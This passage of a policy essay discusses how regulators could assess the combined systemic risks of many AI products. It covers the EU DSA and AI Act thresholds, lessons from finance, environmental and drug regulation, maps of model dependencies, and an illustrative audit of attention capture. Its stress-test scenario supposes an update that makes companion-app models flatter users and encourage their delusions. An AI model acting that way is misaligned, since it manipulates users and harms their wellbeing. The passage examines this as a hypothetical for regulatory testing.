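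The 45-million threshold leaves another gap, because the Commission counts each service's users separately. Ten companion apps with 5 million users each could together reach up to 50 million people, yet none would have to assess its systemic risks. EU legislators asked for an early evaluation of whether the threshold captures the services that give rise to systemic risks (European Commission, 2025). Software that employers and lenders use to score applicants generally isn't an online platform or search engine, so the DSA's assessments won't show whether the same people are being rejected everywhere. The EU AI Act has separate rules for such systems.

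The Commission could make some progress without a new law. Under Article 45, it could invite TikTok, YouTube and Instagram to report the total time that people who use all three apps spend on them, and whether a change to one app shifts that time to the others. Researchers could use Article 40 to request the same measurements from each company for the same weeks. Researchers would still need volunteers to link their accounts in order to measure how much time any one person spends on all three apps.

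## Proposals for assessing many AI products together

A regulator who wanted to know the combined effect of many AI products would first need a law that recognises such effects. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that EU law does so only in part. They compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew out four criteria:

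- scale and scope: the harm reaches a large part of a system
- collective harm: the damage is greater than the sum of the harms to individuals
- irreversibility: some of the damage may be permanent
- complexity: connections between the parts let a failure spread in ways that are hard to predict.

The standard case of systemic risk is a run on one bank that brings down others. For AI, Hacker and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT falsely linking a Norwegian man to child murder. This seriously harmed him, but they wouldn't call it systemic if such errors were rare. False answers become a systemic risk when there are so many that people stop trusting shared sources of information, including evidence in court.

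The criteria have no numerical cut-offs. Hacker's team tried them on large-scale discrimination, false AI output and environmental damage. All three qualified, so it is hard to judge how well the criteria would exclude a widespread but minor nuisance.

The framework also separates four levels at which systemic risk can arise.

| Level | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many products depend on one model or platform | A biased language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at once |
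| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together | Financial firms' models react alike and make market swings worse |
| Model and platform | A platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced sexual images of real people without their consent |
| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into important decisions | Predictive policing software repeats past bias when it decides where to send officers |

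The first two levels fit well when the same people are rejected everywhere, but less well when many products together capture a person's attention. Hacker and colleagues extend the second level to several platforms with similar failures, but ten video apps that each add 8 minutes to a person's day are working as their makers intended.

### Why the AI Act concentrates on the most advanced models

Unlike the DSA, the EU AI Act defines systemic risk. Article 3 defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale to the products that companies build on those models. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to assess and reduce it.

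The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are pieces of words. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The calculation doesn't include the number of users, so a small model behind fifty popular companion apps could stay below the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk using other criteria, including its number of users, but only if it finds capabilities or an impact equivalent to those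 of the most advanced models.

Hacker and colleagues object mainly to the word "specific". If it means that a risk must exist only in the most advanced models, hardly anything qualifies, because older models also discriminate, make false statements and help hackers. If it means that the most advanced models must make a risk significantly greater, help with biological weapons probably qualifies, but false answers may not, since newer models tend to give fewer of them. They would prefer a looser reading, under which the risk need only come from something advanced models can do, such as writing text, but they conclude that the Commission's guidelines support requiring a significant increase in risk.

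Under that reading, someone would have to show that the most advanced writing assistants make a whole country's essays more alike to a significantly greater degree than older assistants do. Showing that writing assistants in general have this effect wouldn't be enough. A model could also lose its status because its rivals had improved, even if just as many people used it in the same way. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target problem.

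There is a good case for a threshold based on computing power. Developers can calculate the figure before release, small companies avoid an expensive duty, and regulators, who have few staff, can concentrate on the most likely sources of danger. The Commission's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The threshold also suits dangers that depend on a new ability in one model, such as help with making a weapon. Hacker and colleagues accept most of these reasons for limiting who has duties, but want the Act to present the limit as a practical choice rather than imply, as it does now, that other models can't cause systemic risk.

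They therefore want legislators to drop the restriction to the most advanced models and the requirement of an impact on the EU market, which is hard to apply to harms to rights or public debate. They also want companies to assess collective harms explicitly and to examine a model together with the platform that contains it. These reforms would make the law cover more aggregate harms, but each company could still comply by assessing only its own products.

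Legislators took up little of this in 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act but did not change the definition of systemic risk or the 10²⁵ presumption. It put the Commission's AI Office in charge of applying the Act to AI systems that are part of, or qualify as, a VLOP or VLOSE. For these systems, which now include ChatGPT, the DSA risk assessment is the starting point. This arrangement should make it easier to examine a model and a platform together, but officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other.

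The European Commission can change the threshold for "systemic" AI models without new legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A higher threshold would keep the list of models short, but it would not help detect harms that come from many ordinary products.

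### What finance does about shared suppliers and shared shocks

Financial regulators have longer experience of harms that no single firm can see. One method is to monitor concentration, the extent to which many firms depend on the same supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. In November 2025 regulators used these registers to name the first critical suppliers to come under direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A similar register of hiring software would show how many of a city's employers rely on the same vendor.

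Regulators can also run a stress test of the whole system. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to the same severe market shock. Each firm's plan looked reasonable on its own, but when the Bank combined the answers, it found that some firms were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make.

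An AI regulator could give the makers of ten companion apps a scenario in which an update makes the model behind six of the apps flatter users and encourage their delusions. Each company would report how soon it would notice the change, how many users the updated model would reach in the meantime, and which model it would switch to. If all six affected companies planned to switch to the same model, the regulator would learn that their apps had no real alternative to a shared model.

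The comparison with finance does not hold for slow harms. Banks' losses have a common unit, and regulators know what a collapse looks like. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes sudden disasters, such as a blackout caused by an error in an AI-run power grid, from gradual erosion, such as growing polarisation on social media. Stress tests suit sudden disasters, but a gradual loss of variety or free time has no specific moment at which the system fails.

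### How environmental law adds up small projects

Environmental assessors deal with gradual damage by adding a project's effects to those of other projects in the same area. *Commission v Ireland*, a 1999 case at the EU's Court of Justice, shows why this is necessary. Irish law required an assessment for peat extraction only if a site covered at least 50 hectares, so smaller sites were not assessed while the bogs kept shrinking. The court ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by setting size thresholds without considering the combined effects that smaller projects could have.

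The DSA's user threshold leaves the same gap for small companion apps. A cumulative assessment would also change how regulators judge a new feature. Suppose ten video apps each add a feature that increases their own use by 8 minutes a day, but 60% of that time comes from the other apps. Each feature then adds a net 3.2 minutes to total use. If the regulator limited the total increase to 15 minutes, four apps could add the feature, but a fifth would bring the increase to 16. The fifth company could fairly complain that it had only done the same as the first four, so the regulator would need a rule for dividing the limit among the companies.

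Adding up the effects of individual projects works better for peat extraction than for apps that take up people's attention. Two companies can't dig up the same hectare of bog, but two apps can compete for the same minute of someone's time, so someone has to measure how much time moves from one product to another. An app may also change every week, whereas a peat company applies for permission before it digs.

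### How drug regulators find dangers after approval

Drug regulators keep looking for harm after they approve a drug, partly because trials rarely include every combination of drugs that patients take. Terfenadine, a hay fever drug sold in the United States as Seldane, was safe for most people who took it alone. In 1990 doctors described a patient who developed a dangerous heart rhythm after taking it with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug that slows the body's breakdown of terfenadine. The Food and Drug Administration required a prominent warning in 1992 and moved to withdraw terfenadine in 1997, once a safer alternative was available.

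In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) take the FDA's practice of linking doctors' observations to population data as one model for monitoring AI. Similarly linked data on AI products might show that people who use both a companion app and a video feed at night sleep worse than people who spend the same total time on only one of them.

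Such a finding would be harder to interpret than the one about terfenadine. The heart problem was rare and distinctive, so a few cases were enough to raise suspicion, whereas many people sleep badly for other reasons. AI products can also change from month to month, while a pill stays the same. Most importantly, AI products, unlike terfenadine, can affect people who don't use them. Drug regulators can learn a lot by comparing people who take a drug with people who don't, but the same comparison for AI products misses these effects on non-users.

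### Maps of which products share a model

All three methods require regulators to know which products depend on which models. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, March 2023) mapped these dependencies. The map contained 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, joined by 356 links. In one chain, a photo-editing product depended on the image generator Stable Diffusion, which depended on LAION-5B, a collection of web images. The map also showed hubs, such as The Pile, a text collection that at least five organisations had used to build models.

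A map like this can reveal concentration that isn't visible from brand names. Suppose ten companion apps each have a tenth of all users. Two randomly chosen users then have a 10% chance of using the same app. But if six of the apps run on one model, three on a second and one on a third, the two users have a 46% chance of depending on the same model (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

Bommasani and colleagues compare the map to the records behind car recalls. The US road safety agency can have every car with a faulty batch of brakes recalled, and investigators can trace a fault that appears in several makes of car to a common part. By contrast, if someone found that LAION-5B contained sabotaged images, nobody would have a reliable way to warn all the companies and users downstream.

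But many of the links are secret. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data behind GPT-4, and companies often don't reveal which model a product uses. The researchers marked such entries "unknown", which at least shows where the gaps are. The map is also hard to keep current, because they compiled it by hand from papers, press releases and news reports, and companies announced more than a dozen products that used GPT-4 in one week of March 2023. Bommasani's team suggested that governments could eventually require companies to keep their entries up to date.

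Even a complete map wouldn't show how much harm a shared model does, since products that share a model don't always fail the same people. Auditors could use the map to choose which products to test together, then record the results in a failure matrix.

### Linking records after release

Stein and colleagues propose that governments collect three kinds of information and link them. The table applies their scheme to hiring.

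| Information | Who usually has it | What it could show about hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Integration of models into products | Companies that host models | Which employers' tools run on the same model |
| Use of each product | Companies that build the tools | How many applicants each tool scores, and for which jobs |
| Impacts and incidents | Public statistics, surveys and reports of harm | Whether applicants whom the tools reject stay out of work longer |

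Linking the records alone would not establish cause and effect. If people stay unemployed longer in regions where employers use the same tool, a weak local economy might explain both. Researchers would still need something like a staggered rollout, but they could use the records to find where one had happened, which outsiders often can't do now.

Companies may object that figures on AI use, broken down by industry or region, would show competitors where to find customers. Stein and colleagues reply that limited publication could encourage useful competition. They also point to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives combined figures from payment companies and has legal power to require data from businesses. Governments could start with voluntary requests, though the companies that agree may differ from those that refuse. Openly released models are harder to cover because people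 can run them on their own computers, where no hosting company can observe their use.

Privacy law can also make joint assessments harder. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check their systems for bias, but forbids them to pass the data to anyone else under this exception. An employer can therefore check its own hiring tool, but auditors can't rely on the exception to pool ethnicity data from twenty employers and see which applicants they all reject.

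Some work by EU bodies could help. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission has drafted a standard form for assessing how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights. From December 2027, certain users of these systems, such as lenders that score applicants' credit, will have to complete the assessment and send the results to a regulator. If the final form asks for the supplier and version of each system, regulators could count how many lenders depend on the same one. An advisory body to the Commission also discussed AI companions in November as a possible subject for its work.

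Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and Uuk describes an open letter asking EU leaders to support it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that such a body was needed very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Those concerns are more about sudden failures than about a gradual loss of time or variety.

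### An audit of attention across feeds, chatbots and companions

An evaluator could combine several of these methods to test whether feeds, chatbots and companion apps together take more time than people want to give them. The numbers in this design are invented to illustrate the calculations such an audit would involve.

Students at colleges for 16- to 18-year-olds would be a suitable population. They are old enough to agree to take part themselves, and many of their friends attend the same college, so the audit could capture effects that pass between friends. The evaluator would invite 100 students at random from each college's register, whether or not they use any of the products. Those who refuse would be asked to answer a few short questions, so that the evaluator can see how they differ from those who take part.

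The main outcome would be excess time, which is the time students spent on each kind of product minus the time they would have preferred to spend. Each Sunday, students would see a record of their week and give their preferred number of minutes for each kind. This measure follows the definition of attention capture and leaves the judgement to the students. A student who is glad to have spent three hours with a companion app has no excess time. A parent might say that those three hours harmed the student anyway, so the evaluator should also measure sleep and report it separately. The outcome that triggers action has to be chosen before the results are known, or each side will choose the one it prefers.

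To protect privacy, software on students' phones and laptops would record how long each product was open but not what it showed. Even the name of a companion app can be embarrassing, so the software would send only each student's daily totals for feeds, chatbots and companion apps. The evaluator would see time spent on individual products only as totals for a whole college. The software would wrongly count time spent with the chatbots inside Instagram and Snapchat as feed time. A smaller group of students could donate their chat histories to show how large that error is.

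The evaluator would then assign whole colleges at random to four groups. The first group's products would stay unchanged. For the others, companies would switch off autoplay, endless scrolling, unrequested notifications and conversations started by companions. They would do this in feeds for the second group, in chatbots and companions for the third, and in all three for the fourth. Only the companies can do this properly, so a regulator would have to persuade or order them to take part. Without them, the evaluator could install software that silences notifications and interrupts each product every 15 minutes, but that would test the interruptions rather than the design of the products.

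Suppose excess time has a standard deviation of 90 minutes and the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 15. With individual assignment, each group would need 16 × (90 ÷ 15)² = 576 students. If 2% of the variation lies between colleges, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, which raises the number to about 1,720. That means 18 colleges per group, or 72 colleges and 7,200 students in all. The results after one term might look like this, in minutes per day:

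| What changes | Feeds | Chatbots | Companions | Total | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 30 | 20 | 200 | 60 |
| Feeds | 110 | 38 | 32 | 180 | 45 |
| Chatbots and companions | 162 | 22 | 8 | 192 | 54 |
| All three | 120 | 24 | 10 | 154 | 25 |

When only feeds change, the feed companies would record a fall of 40 minutes, but half of that time goes to chatbots and companions. The two changes cut total time by 20 and 8 minutes when made separately, and by 46 when made together, because students can then no longer move from one attention-seeking product to another. Students' preferred time also falls, from 140 minutes (200 − 60) to 129, perhaps because they have less reason to be online when their friends aren't.

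A threshold for action needs to allow for uncertainty. The regulator might decide in advance to act if the whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction in excess time lies above 10 minutes a day, or about 60 hours a year. With this sample, the margin of error is about 10 minutes. Changing all three reduces the excess by 35 minutes, with an interval of 25 to 45, so the regulator would act. Changing only feeds reduces it by 15 minutes, with an interval of 5 to 25, and changing only chatbots and companions reduces it by 6 minutes. Neither result meets the threshold, so a regulator who examined each kind of product separately would not act.

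Deciding who should act is harder, because no company caused the 35 minutes alone. Existing rules offer little help. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers of the most advanced models should allocate four responsibilities, from overseeing risks to checking that controls work, but only among people within one company.

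The regulator could divide the total by averaging over the order in which the changes could happen. Changing feeds removes 15 minutes if it comes first and 29 if it comes second (35 − 6), an average of 22. Changing chatbots and companions removes 6 or 20, an average of 13, and the two averages add up to 35. Within each kind of product, the regulator could divide responsibility by each company's share of the minutes. This method is a convention for sharing a joint effect, and companies could reasonably argue for another, so the regulator should choose one before anyone knows who will benefit. The regulator would also need legal power over small companion apps.

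A trial in 72 colleges would be expensive, and a unit of 36 people would have to commission it from outside. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right. The EU already charges the largest platforms a yearly fee under the DSA to fund their supervision. If regulators funded the audit from a similar fee and chose the research team, companies would pay for the audit without choosing who runs it. The team would need to repeat at least part of the trial after the companies change their products, because a company that gives up autoplay may find another way to hold people's attention.
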